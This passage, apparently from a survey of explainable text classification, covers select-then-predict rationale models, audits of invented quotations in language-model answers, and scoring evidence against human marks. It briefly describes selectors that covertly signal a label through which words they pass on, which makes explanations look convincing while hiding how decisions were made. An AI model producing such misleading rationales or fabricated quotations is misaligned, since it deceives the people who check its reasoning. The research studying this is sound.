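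Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the classifiers used the patterns. A coin toss is also an easy baseline to beat. A pattern with one position per word reveals the review's length, which may be related to its label, and if a system gives one label more often than the other, always guessing that label is right more than half the time.

A selector can also control the decision without any code. Zheng and colleagues imagine one that first picks a label, then passes on the three most positive or three most negative words to match. With the Marlow review, a selector that had picked "positive" could pass on "The room was clean", and one that had picked "negative" could pass on the sentence about the air conditioning. In both cases the classifier would predict the label from the ordinary meaning of a real sentence. Because that sentence would support the label, a reader would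 have no reason to suspect that the selector had already picked it.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. In their example, a reviewer is "disappointed" that a film about the history of Iran is so short. The selector might infer the label from "Iran" but send the classifier "disappointed", because that word will lead it to the same label. The hotel's name raises the same problem. A select-then-predict model keeps "Marlow" from the classifier, but the selector still processes the name and can select a complaint because of it.

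Zheng and colleagues conclude that the rationale explains the decision only if people understand how the selector chose it. They tested two older models, one of them Lei and colleagues', by replacing single words in film-review sentences with close synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Even when the label stayed the same, the selection changed in 23% of cases for one model and 34% for the other. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. After seeing ten examples of the model's choices, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, which is close to guessing. The study is small. Unstable selections don't prove that a selector is signaling the label, but they make it hard to rule that out by looking at what it selects.

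### Remedies and their limits

To fix this, Yu and colleagues add a third model, the complement predictor, which predicts the label from the unselected text. The selector incurs a penalty unless the classifier's error is smaller than the complement predictor's by a set margin. In the toy example, if the selector leaves out the air-conditioning complaint, the complement predictor can use it to predict the label, so the selector can lower its penalty by passing the complaint to the classifier.

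For the selector that predicted the label first, this penalty cut the accuracy obtainable from the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the classifier's own accuracy fell only from 87.0% to 85.3%. But 73.6% is still far above the 51.3% that the complement predictor reached when no words were left for it to read. The penalty worked better on a task with 19 possible relations between two words in a sentence, where accuracy from the unselected text fell from 56.6% to 29.1% and the classifier's accuracy rose by one point.

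The complement predictor only tests whether any evidence remains in the unselected text. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could pass on all the relevant passages and add its one- or two-word code. The classifier could then ignore the passages and use the code, and the rationale would look more convincing than before.

Separate training removes the incentive to develop a code. In FRESH, the extraction is fixed before the final classifier exists, so the two can't adapt to each other. But the final classifier can still learn any accidental regularity in the extracts. In Jacovi and Goldberg's test, the pattern of kept positions predicted 54% of FRESH's decisions on film reviews, much closer to chance than the 69% for Lei and colleagues' method. On Evidence Inference, however, the pattern predicted more of FRESH's decisions (39%) than of the older method's (33%, which is chance).

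Jain and colleagues tested more directly whether the extracts carry readable evidence, although they meant the test as a check on plausibility. They asked people to guess the label from the extract alone. A person who has never seen the selector's patterns of choice can't use them to infer the label. From FRESH's continuous extracts, people labeled 92% of film reviews correctly, compared with 84% from random passages of the same length and 99% from human-marked evidence. On MultiRC the figures were 69%, 65% and 87%. So the extracts contain evidence that people can use, but on MultiRC they contain barely more than random passages do. Jain and colleagues also concede that their approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected in the first place."

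Training the selector on evidence marked by people gives it a target other than the classifier's success, but the effect on accuracy varies. Jain and colleagues found that this evidence helped FRESH slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC. When Paranjape and colleagues added marked evidence for a quarter of the training examples, their model nearly matched the full-text model on FEVER and MultiRC but trailed it by more than five points on film reviews. On BoolQ their model scored 63.4, down from 65.2 without marked evidence.

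Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal*, needed marks for only 10% of the examples. They used these to tune a model that predicts whether a sentence implies or contradicts a claim, then used its predictions as training targets for the selector. Their system reached 93.7% accuracy on FEVER, slightly above a full-text model's 93%, but only 72.5% on MultiRC, below the full-text model's 76%. They didn't measure faithfulness because they assumed that a classifier restricted to the rationale is faithful by nature, an assumption that Zheng and colleagues dispute.

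Training on marked evidence makes arbitrary codes unlikely, because people don't mark sentence 2 just because a hotel review is negative. SADM goes further by never training its decision stage on the selector's own choices, so that stage can't learn a code from them. Neither measure prevents a dominant selector. In the example of the film about Iran, Jacovi and Goldberg assume a selector that has learned to imitate human-marked evidence, and "disappointed" is a word a person would mark.

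SADM's decisions can also depend only loosely on good evidence. When its selection recovered no more than half of the marked evidence, its decision was still correct 82% of the time on FEVER and 63% on BoolQ. Some of those selections may have contained adequate evidence that nobody had marked. The model may also have guessed from the wording of the claim or from stored knowledge, since the selection step restricts neither.

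Another approach is to leave an existing classifier unchanged and search for a rationale afterwards. In *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) gradually mask the input, looking for a mask under which the visible words still produce the label but the hidden words do not. The classifier was trained before the search began, so it can't have learned to read labels encoded in the masks. But it made its original prediction from the whole text, which select-then-predict models were built to prevent. Optimization can also find unnatural inputs that happen to trigger a label. Brinner and Zarrieß add noise and favor connected passages to reduce this risk.

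A developer can build the two stages by giving general-purpose language models a separate prompt for each, without training either stage. VeriTrail works roughly this way, although its second prompt also includes context around the selected sentences. Because the stages are not trained together, they have no opportunity to learn a code that signals the label through the choice of sentences. However, the first prompt includes the claim, so the model can judge the claim while selecting sentences and favor those on one side. A developer could reduce this risk by asking for the best evidence both for and against each label.

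## Audits of whether the cited text exists

When a program can't find a quotation in the source, the model may have invented text or only changed a hyphen. An audit that counts every failed search as an invention can overstate how often the model invents text many times over.

An exact search for the cited text rejects formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications alike. Sentence 4 of the hotel review is "The air conditioning rattled all night and nobody came to fix it." A model might shorten it to "The air conditioning rattled all night ... nobody came to fix it", which is only a formatting difference. It might write "The AC was noisy all night and no one repaired it", which is a faithful paraphrase but not a quotation. Or it might write "The air conditioning rattled all night and the manager laughed at us", which invents the second half.

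Auditors therefore work in steps. A program can first match the cited text to the source, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation, allowing for ellipses, or accepting sufficiently similar text. Telling a paraphrase from an invention is harder and requires a person or another language model to compare the meanings of the two texts.

### Quotations in veterinary answers

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, checked whether the text cited in long answers to veterinary questions exists. Six language models answered 67 questions based on real queries, for example about the safety of long-term anti-inflammatory drugs for cats with osteoarthritis. For each question, a search module supplied up to ten articles from PubMed, a database of medical literature. After every factual statement, a model had to give an excerpt from an article, the article's ID and the line numbers.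 The 402 answers contained about 12,650 excerpts, averaging 128 characters.

A program searched for each excerpt on the cited lines and then anywhere in the article, both with and without allowing for ellipses. Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the six models tested, then sorted the unmatched excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and excerpts that were at least partly fabricated. Percentages in the table are shares of each model's total excerpts.

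| Model | Excerpts | Exact match on cited lines | Exact match anywhere in article | At least partly invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,106 | 93.3% | 94.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,983 | 88.5% | 89.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2,378 | 84.4% | 87.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,478 | 80.2% | 80.7% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,590 | 71.4% | 77.0% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2,118 | 41.5% | 49.7% | 14.5% |

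Exact matching alone would have greatly overstated how often GPT-5.4 invented text. About a fifth of its excerpts failed the test, mostly because it shortened quotations with ellipses, but under 1% contained invented text. Mistral Small 4, by contrast, paraphrased about 23% of its excerpts and invented all or part of another 14%. Roughly 30% of its unmatched excerpts were inventions, compared with at most about 15% for any other model.

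The smallest figures in the last column are too uncertain to use for ranking models. Kartáč and colleagues labeled 100 cases by hand to test the Gemini classifier, and it agreed with them on 89. It identified 16 of the 19 excerpts that they considered fabricated. Errors at this rate hardly matter for Mistral, which had about 300 invented excerpts, but Gemini's 0.2% is only about two excerpts, so a couple of misjudgments could double the rate or bring it to zero.

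Citations of non-existent articles were rare. Mistral had the most, with 44 (about 2%), while Gemini and Claude had none. This is encouraging for methods that use pointers, but the models were citing whole articles by ID in long answers, and they had at most ten to choose from. A classifier that cites sentences from a long document may have hundreds of valid numbers, and FiD-Ex sometimes generated numbers higher than the last valid one.

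The line numbers are a closer parallel to sentence markers. If an excerpt matches the article but not the cited lines, the model copied the text correctly but gave the wrong location. This happened with about one in six of Mistral's exactly copied excerpts and one in 14 of DeepSeek's, but with fewer than one in 100 of Gemini's or GPT-5.4's. Some of these errors may be trivial, such as an excerpt that runs one line beyond the stated range. The researchers could detect these errors only because the models had provided quotations as well as line numbers.

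Kartáč and colleagues also tested whether the excerpts supported the answers. They split 1,200 answer passages into 4,986 small claims and had three veterinary students or practitioners judge each one. The annotators considered almost half the claims unsupported by their excerpts, even though five of the six models had invented fewer than 2% of their excerpts. The annotators didn't see the full articles, so some of these claims may have had support elsewhere in the source. A short excerpt also can't easily cover every detail of a passage with four claims on average. Still, a vet using the excerpts to check an answer would face the same gaps.

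### Similarity scores in climate science

In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a similarity score instead of an exact search. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract facts from climate-science papers for a database (for example, that the climate model CESM2 uses CAM6 as its atmospheric component) and supply a supporting passage for each one. A program then scored each passage from 0 to 100 for similarity to the paper's text. The researchers counted every passage below a chosen threshold as a hallucination.

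| Threshold | All passages | Without interpretations of tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75 | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70 | 6.1% | 0.6% |

Leaving out tables and figures changed the result far more than moving the threshold did. Gemini read the original PDFs, but the program searched text that a separate converter had produced from them, and Gemini and the converter often rendered tables differently. A failed match could therefore come from this difference or from a value that Gemini had made up. The lower rates, which exclude tables and figures, leave out any made-up values there.

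The instructions created further mismatches by requiring the model to replace expressions such as "it" and "this model" with full names. Even a model that complied perfectly would not have quoted its source word for word.

A similarity score can also be too forgiving. One common formula is

score = 100 × (1 − d / (m + n))

where m and n are the lengths of the two texts in characters, and d is the number of characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other. "The room was clean" has 18 characters and "The room was not clean" has 22. Inserting "not " takes four characters, so the score is 100 × (1 − 4/40) = 90. A quotation that reverses the meaning of the source would pass at all three thresholds. In a longer passage, the same insertion would lower the score even less.

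The same project shows why checking that a passage supports a fact can't replace checking that the passage exists. In the full run on 2,000 papers, 23,327 of the extracted facts passed every check, and a language model judged 98.96% of them correct. Without the check that each passage appeared in its paper, 845 more facts would have entered the database, and the share judged correct would still have been 98.96%. The judge saw only each fact and its extracted passage, not the paper, so it could judge a fact correct even if both the fact and the passage were invented.

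### Quotations that accompany a label

Organizations that review documents often record their decisions but not the passages behind them. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training a classification model only on such decisions also makes it better at quoting evidence.

The researchers used ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs each contract with the same 17 statements. For each pair, the model decides whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Human annotators marked the evidence for the first two labels, and the researchers withheld these marks until the final evaluation.

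The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in two ways. In label-only training, it learned from 6,477 examples that gave the contract, the statement and the correct label. In rejection sampling, Qwen and the larger Gemma 4 31B first wrote answers with reasoning and quotations. A program discarded every answer with the wrong label, which left no answer for 253 examples. It scored the quotations in the remaining answers by how closely they matched the contract, and kept one answer per example. Qwen then learned from 6,251 of these answers.

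Every system in the test received the same prompt, which asked for a label, a short reason and verbatim quotations. The test covered 2,091 pairs from 123 contracts. The last two columns below refer to the 1,188 pairs for which people had marked evidence. Evidence F1 combines precision and recall against the human marks. The verbatim rate is the share of pairs for which the model quoted something and every quotation appeared word for word in the contract.

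| System | Label accuracy | Evidence F1 | Verbatim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 74.7% | 0.493 | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 0.594 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 0.625 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rejection sampling | 79.7% | 0.556 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.8% | 0.493 | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, labels only | 89.6% | 0.564 | 72.9% |

Label-only training raised Qwen's verbatim rate from 59.7% to 72.9%, although its training answers contained no quotations. Rejection sampling, which favored accurate quotations, raised it to 70.1%. Evidence F1 improved by similar amounts under both methods, and the difference of 0.009 is well within the margin of error.

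It isn't clear why training on labels helped. Among the pairs for which the model quoted something, the share with only verbatim quotations rose from 61.8% to 78.0%. Nayakanti and colleagues suggest that the model got more labels right and therefore quoted evidence for more of the pairs that had any, but by their own figures it quoted something for fewer of these pairs after training (93.4%, down from 96.5%).

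Few of the non-verbatim quotations were complete inventions. For each version of Qwen, the matching program failed to locate only three or four of roughly 1,300 quotations in the contract. However, the program accepted a quotation if one continuous stretch of the contract contained at least 60% of its content words, so some of the located quotations could have included invented phrases. GPT-5.2's verbatim rate may be low because it shortened quotations with ellipses, as GPT-5.4 did in the veterinary audit, rather than because it invented text.

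Accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the evidence, so citations need to be tested separately. Across the six systems, accuracy had a correlation of 0.12 with evidence F1 and 0.20 with the verbatim rate. Six systems are too few for these correlations to be reliable, and the correlation with the verbatim rate falls to −0.27 without the two trained versions of Qwen. Comparisons between individual systems are more informative. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate system without special training, but it had the lowest verbatim rate, and its evidence F1 was no better than that of the untrained Qwen.

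The effect of training is less certain, because the experiment used one dataset, one small model and one training run per method. A different random seed could reverse the order of the two methods. ContractNLI has also been public since 2021, so Qwen's earlier training data may have included its contracts, labels and marked evidence. In that case, the later training may have helped Qwen recall the dataset rather than taught it a general skill.

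### Invented facts in free-text reasons

A search can't check free-text reasons, so people have to compare them with the source. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, did this for a linguistics task that asked models whether a language has a particular feature, such as a certain type of consonant. The fullest prompt listed other known features of the language and evidence from related languages and languages spoken nearby. The model answered yes or no with a rationale of at most two sentences.

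Five students compared 180 rationales from Llama 3.1 70B with the evidence in the prompt. On average, they found contradictions in 20.9% of the rationales, although they agreed only moderately on which ones. This figure doesn't measure how often Llama invented evidence, because a rationale can also contradict the evidence by misjudging its overall direction. For Shan, for example, all the evidence pointed to "no", but Llama answered "yes" and gave only the reason "Insufficient direct evidence".

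Wang and colleagues then examined 60 rationales more closely. Half came from cases that most of the students had marked as contradictory, and half from cases that none of them had marked. None of the 60 cited a fact about the language from outside the prompt. This is reassuring, because facts drawn from a model's memory are one of the main worries about free-text explanations. But a sample of 60 could easily miss a problem that occurs in a few percent of cases. The prompt also contained three example rationales that discussed only the supplied evidence, and Llama may have copied their style.

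Llama kept to the prompt but still misstated it. For Northern Amis, it wrote that the language's observed features didn't provide strong evidence, but the prompt listed none. For Garo, it wrongly predicted implosives, consonants made with an inward flow of air. One reason it gave was that the nearest language with implosives was closer than the nearest one without them, but the nearest with them was 473 km away and the nearest without them was 121 km away.

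None of the five students marked the Garo rationale, so all of them missed a false statement in a short explanation even with the evidence in front of them. A rate based on human reading may therefore be too low, whereas an exact search for quotations tends to give a rate that is too high.

### The missing comparison

We can't tell from these figures whether sentence numbers prevent more fabrications than quotations or free text do. The four studies used different models, tasks and standards of error, and none had the same model classify the same texts while changing only the form of the explanation.

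ContractNLI would be a good basis for such a test because its contracts are already divided into numbered passages, typically about 70 per contract, and people have marked the relevant ones. The prompts could follow the design of Nayakanti and colleagues, who compared a prompt that asked for evidence with one that asked only for a label, and kept the rest of the instructions identical. One prompt could ask for passage numbers, another for verbatim quotations and a third for a short reason in the model's own words. The researchers would need to save the raw output before any software discarded invalid passage numbers, because those are among the errors they want to count.

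To compare the results fairly, people with access to the whole contract could check whether it contains what each explanation attributes to it. The Garo case suggests that they should check one statement at a time. String matching would be unfair because it would penalize a quotation for a missing comma and could not score a free-text reason at all.

They would also need to judge whether each explanation supports the label. If asked for sentence numbers, a model that would have misquoted a clause might instead give the number of an irrelevant one. Mistral's misplaced line numbers suggest this could be common in weaker models. A fourth prompt could ask for both the number and the opening words of the passage.

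The test would need about 2,000 explanations per format to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% rate of invented quotations from a 0.3% rate, which is roughly the share that the matching program could not locate for Qwen. ContractNLI's test set has only 1,188 pairs with marked evidence, so researchers would need more contracts. They should also report label accuracy for each format, in case asking for an explanation changes the decision. In the existing study, the untrained Qwen scored 75.3% when asked for a label alone and only slightly less, 74.7%, when also asked for quotations and a reason.

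## Comparisons with evidence marked by people

A program can check that a cited sentence appears in the text, but deciding whether it supports the label takes judgment. Judging every explanation by hand is slow, so most researchers have people mark the relevant passages in each text once, then score models by how closely their selections match the marks.

### Precision, recall and evidence F1

Suppose a person has marked only sentence 4 of the hotel review, the complaint about the air conditioning, and the model cites sentences 3 and 4. Precision is the share of cited sentences that the person marked, here one of two, or 0.5. Recall is the share of marked sentences that the model cited, here one of one, or 1. Evidence F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

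F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

F1 penalizes a model for citing everything. If a model cited all five sentences, its recall would stay at 1, but its precision would fall to 0.2 and its F1 to 0.33.

Many papers count words, or tokens, instead of sentences. Sentence 4 has twelve words and sentence 3 has four, so citing both gives a precision of 12/16 and a token F1 of 0.86, compared with a sentence F1 of 0.67. Figures from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

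The formula for evidence F1 doesn't include the label. If a classifier called the Marlow review positive and cited only sentence 4, its evidence F1 would be 1, even though a broken air conditioner doesn't support a positive label. When the label is right, a high score suggests that the cited text supports it. A high score with a wrong label means that the model found the evidence for the right answer but still gave the wrong one, a mistake that a reader has a good chance of catching because the citation contradicts the label.

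### The ERASER datasets

Much of this research uses *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection that puts seven existing datasets into one format, with a label and marked evidence for each item. Five of them (BoolQ, MultiRC, FEVER, Evidence Inference and Movie Reviews) contain passages or longer documents. The other two, e-SNLI and CoS-E, contain very short texts in which people highlighted individual words or phrases.

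People don't fully agree on what counts as evidence, which limits how high a model can reasonably score. DeYoung and colleagues report token F1 between annotators of 0.62 on BoolQ, 0.75 on MultiRC, 0.80 on Movie Reviews and 0.87 on FEVER, although the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. The BoolQ and Movie Reviews figures are probably somewhat too high, because they compare each annotator with a majority vote in which that annotator took part.

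The marked evidence can be imprecise. For BoolQ, the evidence for each question is a single passage of about 110 tokens. A program located it by searching Wikipedia articles for the paragraph in the original dataset. The passage contains the answer but often includes much more. For the question of whether a woodchuck and a groundhog are the same, the marks cover nine sentences, S1 to S9, including one about where groundhogs live. S1 alone answers the question, because it describes the groundhog as "also known as a woodchuck". FiD-Ex cited S0 to S3, which gives a precision of 3/4, a recall of 3/9 and an F1 of 0.46. Citing only S1 would have lowered its F1 to 0.20, although most readers would prefer that explanation.

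### What markers changed in FiD-Ex

Lakhotia and colleagues tested the effect of sentence markers by training FiD-Ex with and without them. The version without markers writes its evidence out word by word, as WT5 does. Both versions in the table read only one chunk of each text, and all scores are out of 100.

| Dataset | Token F1, without → with markers | Label accuracy, without → with markers |
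|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 46.9 → 50.3 | 65.4 → 72.9 |
| Movie Reviews | 30.0 → 57.7 | 89.5 → 89.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 14.8 → 29.4 | 64.2 → 63.3 |
| MultiRC | 67.2 → 72.3 | 78.3 → 78.7 |
| FEVER | 71.0 → 83.3 | 92.8 → 92.7 |

Markers improved agreement with the annotators on all five datasets, and label accuracy changed by less than a point on all but BoolQ. The largest gain was on Movie Reviews, where annotators had marked almost nine snippets per review in the training data. The experiment didn't test why, but a model may be more likely to make a mistake or stop early when copying out that many sentences than when writing a short list of markers.

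Markers also reduced the training data needed. With 2,000 training examples from MultiRC, FiD-Ex reached a token F1 of 65.9, whereas Narang and colleagues had found that WT5 scored 0 with fewer than 10,000. Reading more chunks helped most on Evidence Inference, where token F1 rose from 29.4 to 49.8. After extra training on other question-answering datasets, FiD-Ex reached 57.1 on BoolQ, not far below the agreement between people. These results are for a small model from 2020 and don't show how much markers would help a current one.

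These comparisons also don't measure fabrication. Lakhotia and colleagues base their claim that markers eliminate it on the design of their method, and neither the main text nor the appendix reports how many sentences the version without markers invented.

Two of the other scores give an indirect hint. One accepts a cited sentence only if it matches a marked sentence exactly, and the other accepts it if the two overlap by more than half. The two scores are nearly identical on every dataset when markers are used, but without markers the looser score is higher by 7.1 points on Movie Reviews, 3.0 on BoolQ and about one point or less on the others. The difference probably reflects sentences that the model miscopied or cut short. On Movie Reviews, this difference is much smaller than the overall gain, so cleaner copying of nearly correct sentences can't account for most of the improvement. But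 a completely invented sentence would fail both tests, so these scores don't measure how common such sentences were.

The same experiments show that a higher evidence F1 does not always mean more accurate classification. When trained on a quarter of the Movie Reviews data, FiD-Ex reached a token F1 of 50.8 but labeled only 50% of reviews correctly, which is no better than chance. The version without markers had a token F1 of 30.0 but labeled 89.5% correctly.

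### Fifty imperfect explanations

Lakhotia and colleagues also examined 50 random BoolQ cases in which the best version of FiD-Ex didn't match the marked evidence perfectly.

| What FiD-Ex cited | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Some of the marked sentences, and adequate evidence | 36% |
| All the marked sentences and others besides | 30% |
| None of the marked sentences, and inadequate evidence | 12% |
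| None of the marked sentences, but adequate evidence | 8% |
| Other sentences, because the marked ones were cut from the input | 6% |
| Some of the marked sentences, but inadequate evidence | 4% |
| Markers absent from the input | 4% |

In about three quarters of these cases, the citation contained enough evidence or all the marked evidence, so an imperfect score usually didn't mean a bad explanation. The researchers judged adequacy themselves, and at least one printed example seems to be in the wrong category. In the example about whether Kentucky was a southern state in the Civil War, they count the citation as including all the marked sentences, but FiD-Ex missed one of the four.

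The 4% in the last row is two cases, which match the printed examples about Taco Bell and Costa Rica described earlier. FiD-Ex made the same mistake on the question about Harry Potter's Oscars, but the table lists that case under evidence cut from the input. If the printed examples come from the sample of 50, the model cited sentences it never received in at least three cases (6%). Neither percentage is an overall rate, because the sample excludes every case with a perfect score.

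Another example shows how both evidence F1 and a judgment of adequacy can mislead. FiD-Ex wrongly answered yes when asked whether people can make and receive calls in airplane mode. One of the sentences it cited states that normal calls are impossible, although some Nokia phones allow emergency calls. People had marked none of the cited sentences as evidence, so the evidence F1 is 0. The researchers nevertheless judged the evidence adequate. That judgment makes sense only for the correct answer, because the evidence mostly refutes the answer that FiD-Ex gave.

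### Evidence behind right and wrong labels

Elbakian and Carton studied whether models cite worse evidence when their labels are wrong. They prompted GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now several generations old, to give a label and quote the supporting passages rather than list sentence numbers. The prompts included two worked examples for each label.

The researchers used 300 random items from each of five datasets. MultiRC and Evidence Inference also appear in ERASER, although they used a newer version of Evidence Inference. In SciFact, the task is to classify the abstract of a research paper as supporting a scientific claim, contradicting it or containing too little information. WikiAttack consists of comments from Wikipedia discussions, some of which contain personal attacks. HealthFC pairs health claims with medical reviews or trials. The researchers relabeled HealthFC by hand, with some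 help from GPT-4, because its English labels didn't always match the original German verdicts.

The table gives percentages, with GPT-4 first and Gemini second. A response counts as a quotation failure if a string search found none of its quoted passages in the source. The quotation failure figures are for prompts that asked for the evidence before the label.

| Dataset | Quotation failures | Accuracy, label only | Accuracy, label first | Accuracy, evidence first |
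|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 2.0 / 2.3 | 89.3 / 89.2 | 89.7 / 88.5 | 86.1 / 87.4 |
| SciFact | 0.3 / 0.0 | 84.3 / 82.0 | 87.0 / 83.7 | 83.3 / 84.1 |
| WikiAttack | 0.0 / 4.3 | 77.7 / 70.3 | 79.0 / 72.8 | 74.3 / 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference | 40.3 / 25.0 | 80.9 / 76.7 | 87.0 / 83.9 | 88.8 / 83.1 |
| HealthFC | 15.3 / 0.3 | 73.3 / 78.7 | 83.5 / 80.9 | 78.3 / 81.9 |

Quotation failures were rare except on Evidence Inference and, for GPT-4, on HealthFC. Elbakian and Carton suspect that long documents partly explain these exceptions. Their test is lenient because a response with one real and one invented quotation passes.

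The paper concludes that the order of label and evidence doesn't matter. That holds for Gemini, but the paper also reports significant differences for GPT-4 on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. GPT-4 was four or five points more accurate on these datasets when it gave the label first than when it wrote the evidence first and could draw on it for the label.

They also report that asking for evidence substantially improved accuracy on Evidence Inference and HealthFC. However, their figures for asking for evidence first include only responses with a valid quotation. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's 88.8% is 159 correct labels out of 179, which leaves out the other 121 items. If those items were harder than average, excluding them would have raised accuracy even if no decision had improved. Counting all 121 as errors would give 53%.

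The next table compares GPT-4's evidence for right and wrong labels, again with the evidence first.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Evidence F1, right → wrong | Recall, right → wrong | Precision, right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 41 of 294 | 0.71 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.84 → 0.63 |
| SciFact | 50 of 299 | 0.76 → 0.11 | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.84 → 0.12 |
| WikiAttack | 77 of 300 | 0.85 → 0.15 | 0.94 → 0.92 | 0.85 → 0.18 |
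| Evidence Inference | 20 of 179 | 0.62 → 0.38 | 0.62 → 0.33 | 0.69 → 0.48 |
| HealthFC | 55 of 254 | 0.37 → 0.29 | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.44 → 0.36 |

Gemini showed the same sharp drops on SciFact (0.80 to 0.14) and WikiAttack (0.82 to 0.16), but no drop on MultiRC. Some of its other figures are inconsistent. On Evidence Inference, for example, its average F1 for right labels is 0.83, while its average precision is 0.63 and recall 0.61. An item's F1 can't exceed the midpoint between its precision and recall, so if all three averages cover the same items, the average F1 can't exceed 0.62. The F1 figures may leave out some items, such as those where precision and recall are both 0 and the formula divides by zero.

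When the label is wrong in SciFact and WikiAttack, the precision of the selected evidence falls sharply, but recall hardly changes. Elbakian and Carton take these results as a hopeful sign, because a person can catch mistakes by checking the evidence if wrong labels usually come with wrong evidence. However, if the model were selecting the wrong parts of the text, recall would fall too.

A likely cause is the items with no marked evidence. WikiAttack has evidence marked only in comments that are attacks, and a SciFact claim labeled as having too little information has no supporting passage to mark. The paper doesn't state how it scores such items. Under a common rule, a model gets a perfect score if it also cites nothing. If it cites something, its recall is 1, because there was no evidence to miss, and its precision and F1 are 0.

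If a model labels 80 of 100 harmless comments correctly and cites nothing for them, those 80 get an F1 of 1 under this rule. If it labels the other 20 as attacks and quotes a passage from each, those 20 get an F1 of 0. Evidence F1 then separates right labels from wrong ones perfectly, whichever passages the model quoted. The 20 errors have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0, close to the 0.92 and 0.18 in the table. This suggests that most of GPT-4's errors on WikiAttack were false alarms, and that their low score adds little beyond the fact that the label was wrong.

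The quotation may still help a moderator, who can read it and see that it attacks nobody, as in the barbecue example. But evidence F1 doesn't measure how often moderators would notice this.

MultiRC and Evidence Inference avoid this problem because they have marked evidence for every label. When GPT-4's label was wrong, its evidence F1 was 0.12 lower on MultiRC and 0.24 lower on Evidence Inference, where there were only 20 errors. So bad evidence does tend to accompany wrong labels, but the connection seems much weaker than the figures for SciFact and WikiAttack suggest. On MultiRC, someone who checked only whether the cited passages were relevant would miss many of the wrong labels.

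### Missed, confounding and misread evidence

Elbakian and Carton next asked why the models chose wrong labels. They gave each model the same items again with the human-marked evidence in the prompt, then sorted the errors by whether the model had found most of that evidence the first time and whether it now chose the right label.

- **Missed evidence:** the model had found little of the marked evidence and chose the right label once it received it.
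- **Unexplained:** the model had found little of the marked evidence and was still wrong after receiving it.
- **Confounding evidence:** the model had found the marked evidence but chose the right label only when the prompt supplied it. The researchers infer that other passages had misled it.
- **Misread evidence:** the model had found the marked evidence and was wrong both times.

One claim in SciFact is that gene expression hardly varies across genetically identical cells. According to the first sentence of the abstract, such cells can look and behave very differently. GPT-4 cited nothing and answered that there was too little information. When given that sentence, it correctly answered that the abstract contradicts the claim, so its original error was missing the evidence.

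The table adds together the errors of both models.

| Dataset | Missed | Unexplained | Confounding | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 11 | 21 | 14 | 32 |
| SciFact | 14 | 17 | 54 | 13 |
| WikiAttack | 5 | 9 | 66 | 85 |
| HealthFC | 64 | 23 | 13 | 9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20 | 12 | 9 | 16 |

On MultiRC, SciFact and WikiAttack, the model had found the marked evidence in most of the cases it got wrong. Elbakian and Carton welcome this, because a person can correct a misreading if the right passage is shown but can't easily notice that a passage is missing. HealthFC is the clearest exception. The model missed evidence in 64 of its 109 errors there, so a reader who saw only the citations would often have lacked the passage needed to correct the label.

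Items without marked evidence complicate this analysis too. If a harmless comment is automatically given a recall of 1, a false alarm is counted in one of the last two columns, although there was no evidence for the model to find or misread. Supplying the evidence can also reveal the label, because only attacks have any. On WikiAttack, GPT-4's accuracy was 91.7% when it was given only the marked evidence, compared with 77.7% when it was given the full comment. Misreading is the most common category in the MultiRC row, which is easier to trust.

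### Open models and human rationales

In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle tested four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral). They asked each model to classify a text and then pick out the words or passages that supported its answer.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa instead of F1, because F1 depends on how much text people mark. If people mark half the words and a model picks half at random, its F1 will be about 0.5. If both choose a tenth of the words, it will be about 0.1, although the model is guessing in both cases. Kappa corrects for this:

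κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the hotel example, where the person marks sentence 4 and the model cites 3 and 4, they agree on four of the five sentences, an agreement of 0.8. The person marks 20% of the sentences and the model 40%, so chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or about 0.55. Random selection gives a kappa of about 0 regardless of how much text people mark.

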